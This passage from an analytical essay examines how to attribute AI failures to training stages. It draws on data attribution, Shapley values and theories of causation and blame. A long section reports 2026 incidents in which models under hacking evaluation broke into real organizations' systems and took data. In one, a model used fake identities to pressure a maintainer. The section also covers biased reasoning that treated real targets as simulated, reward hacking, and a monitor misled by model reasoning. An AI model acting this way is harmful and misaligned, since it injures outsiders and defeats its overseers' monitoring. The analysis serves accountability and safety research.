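The method works less well when the cause of a fault is spread across training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and labels them all as the same object. The finished model then gives that label to any image with the pattern. The scores clearly separated poisoned batches from clean ones when the poisoned images were in batches of their own, but could not single out any part of training when the attacker had mixed some into every batch, because every part contributed about equally to the fault.

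"Training" would be a poor label for this attack anyway, because the poison entered with the data, before any update took place. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend methods that score individual examples, but these methods can disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 of them on seven language models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. When methods used different kinds of information, such as the model's gradients (the directions in which training would adjust its weights) or the words two texts have in common, their rankings of the training data as a whole agreed little. An investigator's choice of method could therefore determine which data they blame.

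Reinforcement learning, where OpenAI located the origin of both ChatGPT faults, is harder still. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a known behavior in a small language model, then tried to identify the training steps responsible. Picking the steps with the largest gradients, without looking at the behavior, found them more than four times as often as chance. In two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method designed for the purpose. Large updates may look responsible for almost any behavior, so a method needs to beat picking by gradient size before anyone relies on it. Zhang and colleagues did not test their estimator on reinforcement learning.

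### Why early stages are hardest to attribute

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far their estimate can be from the true effect:

error ≤ ½ · L · D² · exp(2ηΛ(K − k))

K is the last training step and k is the first step of the stage, so K − k is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. D is the total size of the changes the stage made, η is the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), and Λ measures how unstable training is. L combines several properties of the loss and the performance measure.

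The exponential factor matters most. If 2ηΛ is 0.001, the factor is about 2.7 with 1,000 steps remaining and about 22,000 with 10,000 remaining. A small error in the estimated difference between the two models can grow at each step, so it has more steps in which to grow when the stage is early. The size of the stage also matters, since doubling D quadruples the limit.

This is an upper bound, so the actual error can be much smaller. The CelebA results fit the expected pattern, with correlations rising from 0.55 to 0.70 to 0.84. The X-ray results do not, because the last stage had the lowest correlation. Each X-ray stage had only about 40 steps, so the exponential could grow little, and something else about the Vietnamese images or that stage's training must have had a larger effect.

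Pretraining is a language model's first training stage, makes the largest changes and can last hundreds of thousands of steps. The guarantee is therefore weakest for pretraining, which Anthropic considers the main source of Claude's blackmail.

### Scale, records and stage boundaries

The full calculation accounts for how a change in each weight affects every other weight. A model with 7 billion weights has about 49 quintillion such pairs. Zhang and colleagues save work by treating each layer of the network separately, which ignores effects between layers. In their timing tests, the largest language model had 410 million weights, and they trained only 788,000 additional ones attached to it. The correlation with retraining was still between 0.88 and 0.97 for that model, but each test covered a stage of just 20 steps. They describe applying the method to large models as an open research question.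 Their formulas also assume a simpler updating rule than Adam, which developers of large language models commonly use.

The estimator also requires the weights, gradients, momentum and settings from throughout training, which few developers are likely to keep. Saving them made training the image networks three to six times slower, but added only 10 to 20 percent to training time when the researchers trained a few added weights. If nobody saved these records, an investigator would have to reconstruct the process from occasional snapshots. A hospital that bought the triage model would need the vendor's help to do any of this.

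Someone then has to decide where each stage begins and ends. In many projects the developers have already done so by running pretraining and fine-tuning as separate jobs. Otherwise the auditor chooses, as Zhang and colleagues did when they cut a single run into ten parts. The choice affects the result because the estimator adds up updates. If the auditor merges a stage that scores +5 with a neighboring one that scores −5, the combined stage scores zero.

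Developers can also eliminate a stage without changing the training data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares staged training with a unified version that uses the same data but mixes the midtraining portion into pretraining or reinforcement learning. The unified version has no midtraining stage to skip, so an auditor would have to ask about the data instead. Similarly, if the reward behind OpenAI's goblins acted in the same updates as other rewards, skipping steps could not isolate its effect.

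### What it means to skip pretraining

Skipping pretraining would literally mean starting post-training with random weights. The resulting model would probably never attempt blackmail, because it could barely write a sentence. By this measure, pretraining would be responsible for nearly everything a chatbot does, good or bad, so the measure is no help to an investigator.

Zhang and colleagues introduce their method with a picture of a language model answering "Paris", in which credit for the answer is divided among pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. But their experiments don't measure pretraining's effect, because the models for faces, comments and X-rays were all already pretrained and the experiments skipped only later stages.

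A more useful comparison changes part of the pretraining data and keeps the rest. Tice and colleagues did this by adding or removing text about AI. Baines and colleagues used a similar control for midtraining, replacing their documents about the shipping charter with the same amount of unrelated text. The control model had as much training as the model trained on the charter documents, so any difference between the two came from the content.

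Even with that control, the measured effect of midtraining depended on which examples the researchers used later, in fine-tuning. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them. Midtraining on the charter made no difference on those five, because both models learned to follow them from the examples. On the other two, the largest model followed the rules 53 percent of the time with midtraining, up from 19 percent without it.

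Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found an even stronger dependence between stages in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic puzzles set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. They varied how much of the pretraining data used a second context, always with the simplest puzzles, and then applied the same reinforcement learning on puzzles from both contexts. When the second context made up 0.1 percent of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve harder puzzles in it. When it made up 1 percent, reinforcement learning taught them to solve even the hardest ones.

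Removing either the early exposure or the later rewards took away most of this ability, so neither stage alone accounts for it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues more generally that earlier training can supply basic skills that reinforcement learning then combines and strengthens. Harmful abilities could develop in the same way.

### Joint causes and redundant causes

Suppose an assistant sometimes reveals private information, and its training had two flaws. The pretraining data included leaked customer records, and a post-training reward favored complete answers over discreet ones. The developer trains four versions of the model and finds that the failure rate is 0 percent with neither flaw, 1 percent with either one alone, and 10 percent with both.

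Fixing the pretraining flaw would reduce the failure rate from 10 to 1 percent, so its but-for effect is 9 percentage points. The same is true of the post-training flaw. The two effects add up to 18 points, more than the total failure rate of 10 percent, because 8 of the 10 points occur only when both flaws are present and each but-for effect includes all 8. Zhang, Du and colleagues' definition of a stage's effect would also count those 8 points twice.

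The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids the double counting. It adds the flaws one at a time, notes how much each raises the failure rate when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. If the pretraining flaw comes first, it adds 1 point and the post-training flaw adds 9. In the other order, the numbers are reversed. Each flaw therefore gets (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 points, and the shares add up to 10. In general, with n flaws, the share of flaw i is

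φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other flaws, |S| is the number of flaws in the set, and v(S) is the failure rate when only those flaws are present. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the flaws in S come before i.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this rule, the Shapley value, to divide a group's blame among its members. It is the only rule that meets their three requirements: the shares must add up to the whole, renaming the members must not change their shares, and a member who contributes at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another must get at least as much blame in the first.

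It is not clear that the shares should add up to the whole. Friedenberg and Halpern describe an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the taste of a stew. The taste comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient is responsible for a definite amount of it. The systems-safety objection to ranking the causes of the Tempe crash is similar. In the example, the Shapley value splits the 8 shared points evenly, but nothing about the model shows that half belong to pretraining.

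*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes another rule, which satisfies a requirement the Shapley value violates, but its shares need not add up to the total. The Shapley value also quickly becomes impractical to measure exactly, because the number of model versions required doubles with each added flaw and reaches 1,024 for ten flaws.

Redundant causes create the opposite problem. Suppose instead that either flaw alone produces the full 10 percent failure rate, and having both does not raise it.

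| | Joint causes | Redundant causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate with neither flaw | 0% | 0% |
| With the pretraining flaw only | 1% | 10% |
| With the post-training flaw only | 1% | 10% |
| With both flaws | 10% | 10% |
| But-for effect of each flaw | 9 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each flaw | 5 points | 5 points |

Each flaw's but-for effect is now zero, as with the faulty cable and the gap in the data in the triage case. An investigator who tested the flaws one at a time would clear both. Each flaw's Shapley value is again 5 points, because whichever flaw comes first adds 10 points and the other adds none.

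But the Shapley value is the same in both columns, even though the remedies are very different. When the causes are joint, the developer can eliminate nine tenths of the failures by fixing whichever flaw is cheaper to fix, but when they are redundant, fixing only one flaw achieves nothing. The but-for effects show this difference, so they are more useful than the Shapley value for choosing a remedy, even though they are a poor way to divide responsibility. The four failure rates are more informative than either summary.

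### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to revise the but-for test so that it recognizes redundant causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews an influential attempt by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Their account concerns actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

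Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Neither passes the but-for test, because the forest would have burned without it. Halpern and Pearl allow us to apply the test to a different situation, in which the arsonist drops no match. There, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the match counts as a cause, and so would both flaws in the redundant example.

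The definition has to restrict which situations can be used in the test. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Billy's throw, even though Billy didn't break it. The definition excludes his throw by also requiring a check of the steps in between. His rock never hit the bottle, and when that fact is held fixed, his throw cannot explain why the bottle broke. This works only if the model of the event includes a variable for whose rock hit.

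Much therefore depends on the causal model, because a cause can't appear in the answer unless someone included it as a variable. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. An incident form limits the answer in a similar way, since nobody can record procurement as the cause if the form has no entry for it.

Halpern also describes an extension that accounts for what is normal. If none of a hospital's hundred doctors treats a patient, only the doctor assigned to him has done something abnormal, so the extension counts that doctor's omission as a cause but not the other 99 doctors' omissions. This formalizes the reason for blaming Anthropic's safety training, rather than novelists, for failing to prevent blackmail.

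The definition is still unsettled. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) sets out three versions. Under all three, anything that passes the but-for test is a cause, but they treat redundant causes differently. Under the newest and strictest version, the lightning and the match together form one cause, and neither is a cause by itself. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes a rival definition and argues that it handles Halpern and Pearl's examples at least as well.

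These definitions determine whether something was a cause, but not to what degree. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one supporter's vote could change the result, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

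Each of the assistant's flaws has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the failure needed both, and 1/2 if either would have been enough. So this measure distinguishes the two cases that the Shapley value treats alike. But the degrees needn't add up to 1, so they don't divide responsibility between the flaws. Chockler and Halpern point out a weakness in the measure. A candidate's only supporter in a 1–0 vote has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred supporters in a 100–99 vote, although the hundred might reasonably feel that they share the responsibility.

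The degree of responsibility applies to a single event, but the experiments measure failure rates, which may not show what happened in a particular case. In the joint example, eight of ten failures could have needed both flaws, one only the pretraining flaw, and one only the post-training flaw. Alternatively, nine could have needed both flaws, while either flaw alone would have caused the tenth. All four failure rates would be the same in both scenarios, so someone filling in a form about one of those ten failures would need to rerun that conversation on the other versions of the model.

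### Causal share and blame

Even a precise measurement of causes would not settle who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what a person had reason to expect before acting.

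They add that the relevant beliefs may be the ones a person should have had. For example, a doctor might give a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. He is not to blame if we judge him by his own beliefs, but he bears considerable blame if the danger was well documented and he should have checked.

In the joint example, this could distinguish between two teams with equal causal shares, since each flaw has a Shapley value of 5 points. Suppose the pretraining team had reason to expect only a 5 percent chance that post-training would add the second flaw. It could then expect leaving in the customer records to raise the failure rate by 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9, or 1.4 percentage points. The post-training team could test the pretrained model and discover that it already leaked information. If it did, or should have, it could expect its reward to add 9 points,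 so it would bear more responsibility than the pretraining team.

The teams can also be to blame as a group. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a hundred fishermen wipe out the fish in a lake by overfishing. Each correctly believes that his own restraint would make no difference, so hardly anyone is to blame individually. Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask how hard it would have been for the group to coordinate. If an agreement would have been easy, the group is quite blameworthy, and its members share that blame. Two training teams in the same company could usually arrange a joint test fairly easily.

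Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault. A stage may reflect earlier choices about data, labeling and infrastructure that the people running it did not make. They add that a developer could selectively publish only the favorable scores.

Their experiment is also limited to training. Evaluation does not update a model's weights, so its score would always be zero, even when a better test would have stopped a release, as one probably would have for the flattering version of ChatGPT. The experiment gives no score to system prompts, permissions or release decisions. Comparing the whole product with and without each one could extend the definition to them. This would often take less compute than the training experiments, because changing a permission and repeating the test doesn't require retraining the model.

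## The 2026 Claude break-ins: configuration error, alignment failure or both

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models being tested on their hacking skills broke into real organizations' computer systems. The test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic published accounts of the break-ins on July 30, August 31 and September 9. At first it mostly blamed the internet connection, but later it also blamed the models' conduct. Because it had kept the transcripts, its researchers could replay parts of the runs with one detail changed, which gives unusually direct evidence about causes.

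### Four break-ins in one partner's tests

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. An outside partner, Irregular, built the environments. In the prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but did not tell them which systems they could attack. The models did have internet access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. As usual in such tests, they ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

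Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. Anthropic found them by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name, and in four runs it entered the company's systems and took data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It then searched elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognized the company as real.

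In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a second misconfiguration, in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. In the same run, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

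### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

| Post | Diagnosis | Main evidence | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 30 | Mainly an operational failure | The models' written reasoning; the newest model stopped by itself | Cyber tests halted; more monitoring and closer checks on partners planned; more training on conduct like Mythos 5's |
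| August 31 | Operational failure, plus motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm for a narrow task | A preliminary study of the incidents; an experiment with flawed training environments | A monitor that blocks escapes; stronger isolation; rules for partners; continued repair of training environments |
| September 9 | A configuration error that exposed biased reasoning and recklessness; no single cause found in training | Replays of edited transcripts; questions put to the models mid-run; a search of training records | New alignment tests; more alignment training; work on monitors that a model's reasoning can't mislead |

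Anthropic uses "motivated reasoning" and "biased reasoning" for the same fault, reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The July diagnosis relied on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have used those statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

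The September post still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and holds that the incidents would not have occurred in properly isolated environments. The word "proximate" is odd, because the models' actions came later and were closer to the harm.

### Replaying the runs

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of them likely to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. The model could therefore recognize the evidence as real, but it interpreted the same evidence differently while pursuing the task.

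The researchers then edited the transcript, adding signs that the internet was real just before the point where the model committed to uploading the package. The model said that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, yet it still acted outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time. This counts against the July explanation, because if a mistaken belief had caused the behavior, correcting the belief should have changed it. Belief did matter when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

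Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for it to take part. Adding a registration record showing that the company was long established made little difference to how often the model acted against it (69 percent before, 67 after). A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. "Alignment failure" therefore covers two faults in these incidents, and clearer signs that the company was real would not have stopped Opus 4.7.

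In July, Anthropic cited the unreleased research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. When they changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. The lack of a way out therefore passes the but-for test, and because it was a fault in the design of the exercise, this result strengthens the operational diagnosis.

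The researchers also replayed the same situations with different models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself declined to proceed in about 23 percent of replays, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined every time. So a different model would probably have stopped there, even with the same open connection. But Opus 5 almost never declined when the researchers put it at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbors.

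For the Mythos 5 break-in at least, the open connection and the model's conduct look like joint causes, as in the earlier example of the assistant with two training flaws. The replays are short, though, and start from a transcript in which a model has already misbehaved. Anthropic found that this setup affects the results. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

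That result is also relevant to a remedy from July, when Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. The prompt comes at the start of a run that may last more than a thousand actions. Stating the scope there might still work better than a late reminder, because the model would read it before it began to act harmfully, but the replays did not test that.

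### Whether the remedies followed the diagnosis

Anthropic either had most of the remedies under way before it changed its diagnosis or would have needed them under either diagnosis. It stopped its cyber tests on July 23, a week before it published any explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) then announced the blocking monitor, the stronger isolation and the rules for partners. Under these rules, partners should provide no internet access by default, confirm that a task can be solved, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. These measures all follow from the July diagnosis, although Anthropic announced them together with the broader one.

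The work on training began even earlier. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it began overhauling its training environments. Later models also show less biased reasoning in Anthropic's tests, although the company was not tracking that fault closely until it investigated the break-ins. If the improvement is real, it came from changes Anthropic made for other reasons.

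Some remedies do depend on the later diagnosis. Anthropic added its first alignment test built on a hacking exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution. Monitoring is the other example. An existing monitor reviews transcripts after a run and reads the model's reasoning along with its actions. On the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A company that stopped at the operational diagnosis would still have added monitoring, but it might have relied on a monitor that the model's reasoning could mislead.

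The posts are imperfect evidence of what Anthropic decided and when. The July post was a quick disclosure, and the September post focuses on alignment because the August post had already covered security.

### The flawed training environments

During reinforcement learning, a model practices in environments, each with its own task and reward. A flawed environment may let the model earn the reward by cheating, known as reward hacking, or may contain a task the model can only complete by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month in April and flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned the flagged environments to the mix only after repairs.

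Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. The 10 percent figure is a share of environments, so it doesn't measure how much training took place in them or what the models learned there.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. The model worked hard for high scores and was willing to cause harm to get them. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, it broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the cyber simulations.

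The comparison with the untouched model is good evidence that concentrated reward hacking can produce this kind of behavior, but it does not establish what caused the break-ins. Anthropic only hypothesizes that they were "at least partially related" to flaws it had failed to remove, and it cautions that cheating in training is not the sole cause of alignment problems, including those in these incidents.

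The September results give another reason for caution. In a simplified version of the OpenAI incident, the deliberately mistrained model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in none. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, however, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Mythos 5 evidently did not show a weaker form of every behavior that training in the 80 environments produces.

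Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's actual training. In about 0.025 percent of practice episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. This resembles the break-ins, except that in training the model was right about being in a simulation. But the behavior became rarer as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have consistently taught it. Anthropic concluded that it had not found a definitive root cause.

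Anthropic did find that it had made one mistake, which was to remove a few early environments designed to teach restraint from Mythos 5's training. One such environment made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained a first version of the model with these environments, but left them out of a second because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version's training also penalized unnecessary questions. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the environments probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad conduct.

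To test this, the researchers resumed training from a version of the model midway through reinforcement learning, using more alignment environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the midway version. Zhang, Du and colleagues tried to approximate this kind of retraining experiment. The result is better evidence that adding alignment environments reduces biased reasoning than that removing them caused it, because the new branch had a broader set of environments than the few Anthropic had removed.

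The regretted decision changed the training, relied on an evaluation, and was in effect a choice of which product to ship. That makes it as hard to assign to a single lifecycle stage as the release of the flattering ChatGPT update.

### The UK case, where internet access was deliberate

On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

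| | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the prompt said about it | That there was none | No instruction to avoid it |
| Developers' filters against hacking | Off | Off |
| Permitted solution | Out of reach in some runs | Wrongly ruled out by the prompt in some runs |
| Models that acted against outsiders | Four Claude models | Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |

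In July, Anthropic put much weight on having falsely told its models that there was no internet access. AISI's prompt did not mislead Mythos 5 in that way, but the model still described real people as part of the exercise. The false statement may have contributed to the earlier break-ins, but the behavior can occur without it.

The comparison can't show how much any of the shared conditions mattered. In both settings, models without filters worked for many hours on hard hacking exercises with an open connection and no monitor able to stop them in time. The tasks, prompts and software differed, so the frequency of misconduct in one setting is weak evidence of its frequency in the other.

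AISI's own runs isolate the model's contribution better because different models faced the same challenge. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. This suggests that something about Mythos 5 contributed, though some of the other models may have lacked the skill to get as far.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's replays of the incident. When a run grows too long for a model to hold in full, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited this summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. They simulated everything that followed. After about four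 additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced that to 3 of 25.

AISI thinks the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions suggests that its alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training favored reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets the model continue its task. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. An outside investigator can vary the prompt, the summary and the model, but can't assign the fault to a training stage without the developer's records.

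They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Among Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 did so in 1 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

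Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23, alongside AISI's findings. In August, Anthropic had first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it was describing Mythos 5's use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. Anthropic's emphasis had moved from the test to the model, as it had in the company's accounts of its own incidents.

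The two organizations still disagree about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the explanation as either improved training or awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's scenarios, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to credit the improvement to alignment. Anthropic's experiment with extra alignment environments favors the training explanation, but it also measured behavior in simulated tests, and a model that recognized those tests would have scored well too.

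The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations, compared with 0.3 percent in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful action, and its automated tester tried to provoke them.

### Criticism and the METR investigation

Several commentators thought the test setups explained most of what happened. Willison was surprised that AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access. Because the filters were also disabled, he found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly argues that Anthropic's four incidents reflect a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures, because all four happened in one partner's environments.

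Both arguments explain why the models could reach real systems, but they explain less well why Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often than other models facing the same challenge. The shared partner is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four incidents also share a developer, and Anthropic's own software caused the failed exit in the Opus 4.6 case.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the September document contradicts the July explanation. That is fair about the models' beliefs, where Anthropic admits it was wrong, but less so about the configuration error, which Anthropic treats as decisive in both posts. Anthropic had also already written in July that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior, whatever the model believed.

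Anthropic investigated its own models and tests, so an outside review would be valuable. In September it announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR was to have wide access to transcripts and employees, who could share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

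METR's other recent work on Anthropic deals with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report Anthropic wrote in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If similar terms apply to its work on the break-ins, METR may be able to publish its conclusions but not the evidence others would need to check them.

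### Real harm during an evaluation

Companies run evaluations to find faults before anyone gets hurt, and the blackmail tests did so. In the 2026 break-ins, the harm happened during the evaluation. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company. One of the four models that entered real systems was a research model that the public never used.

The label "evaluation" is correct for these incidents in three senses. The harm occurred during an evaluation, the open connection came from that evaluation's setup, and Anthropic's earlier alignment tests had missed the models' faults. The label is therefore as ambiguous as "testing", Scott and Yampolskiy's tag for the Uber crash, and it leaves out training's role.

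"Deployment" is also defensible under Chen and colleagues' definition, since these models had tools and permissions. Anthropic regarded the run as a test, but that made no difference to the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered. Still, a reader would probably take "deployment" to mean that a released product had failed, and the released products had protections that the tested models lacked. When Anthropic ran the hacking filters from its public models over the first three incidents, each filter flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. These models were more dangerous to outsiders before release than they would have been afterward, so a reporting rule that applied only after release would miss the riskier period.

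AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson about where to put safeguards, writing in its October post on the incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. It treated alignment as an additional dimension of what had gone wrong. The incident would also be awkward to record because AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. The stage of harm would therefore be blank, even though Mythos 5's conduct was at least as troubling as in the incidents where it succeeded.

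## How incident databases and official report forms record causes

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page classifies 988 cases from a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Its Timing field lists 958 of them as "post-deployment", 22 as "pre-deployment" and 8 as "other". The field does not record causes, so these figures don't show that 97 percent of AI failures begin after release.

The field mostly records when a harm occurs. Its definition refers to the lifecycle stage at which a risk is "presented as occurring", and it treats a system as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database counts an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment as an incident. Most systems can't hurt anyone until people use them, so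 most reported harms will fall after deployment, whatever caused them. The gap in the triage model's records arose during data collection, and the reward that helped make ChatGPT flatter its users was introduced in post-training, but both incidents would count as post-deployment.

The definition isn't entirely consistent. Its example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a coding error, which classifies the risk by when the fault was introduced. If such an error harms a user a year after release, the incident is "pre-deployment" according to the example but "post-deployment" according to the rest of the definition. Only 22 incidents are classified as pre-deployment, so the classification evidently follows the rest of the definition.

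A pre-deployment label wouldn't identify a cause either. The Tempe crash and Anthropic's 2026 break-ins would both get that label because neither involved end users, even though their causes had little in common. Almost nothing else in the database would qualify.

The neighboring Entity field records who or what a source presents as the main cause. It lists AI for 699 incidents, humans for 281, and something else or an unclear cause for 8. A decision by the system counts as AI, while a person's choice of poor training data counts as human. The triage case fits both, since the vendor chose the records and the model then gave the patient a low score.

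Simon Mylius used software to assign these labels, so some are probably wrong. But better labeling wouldn't change the Timing result much, because the annotators would still be recording when the harm occurred.

### Reported incidents compared with predicted risks

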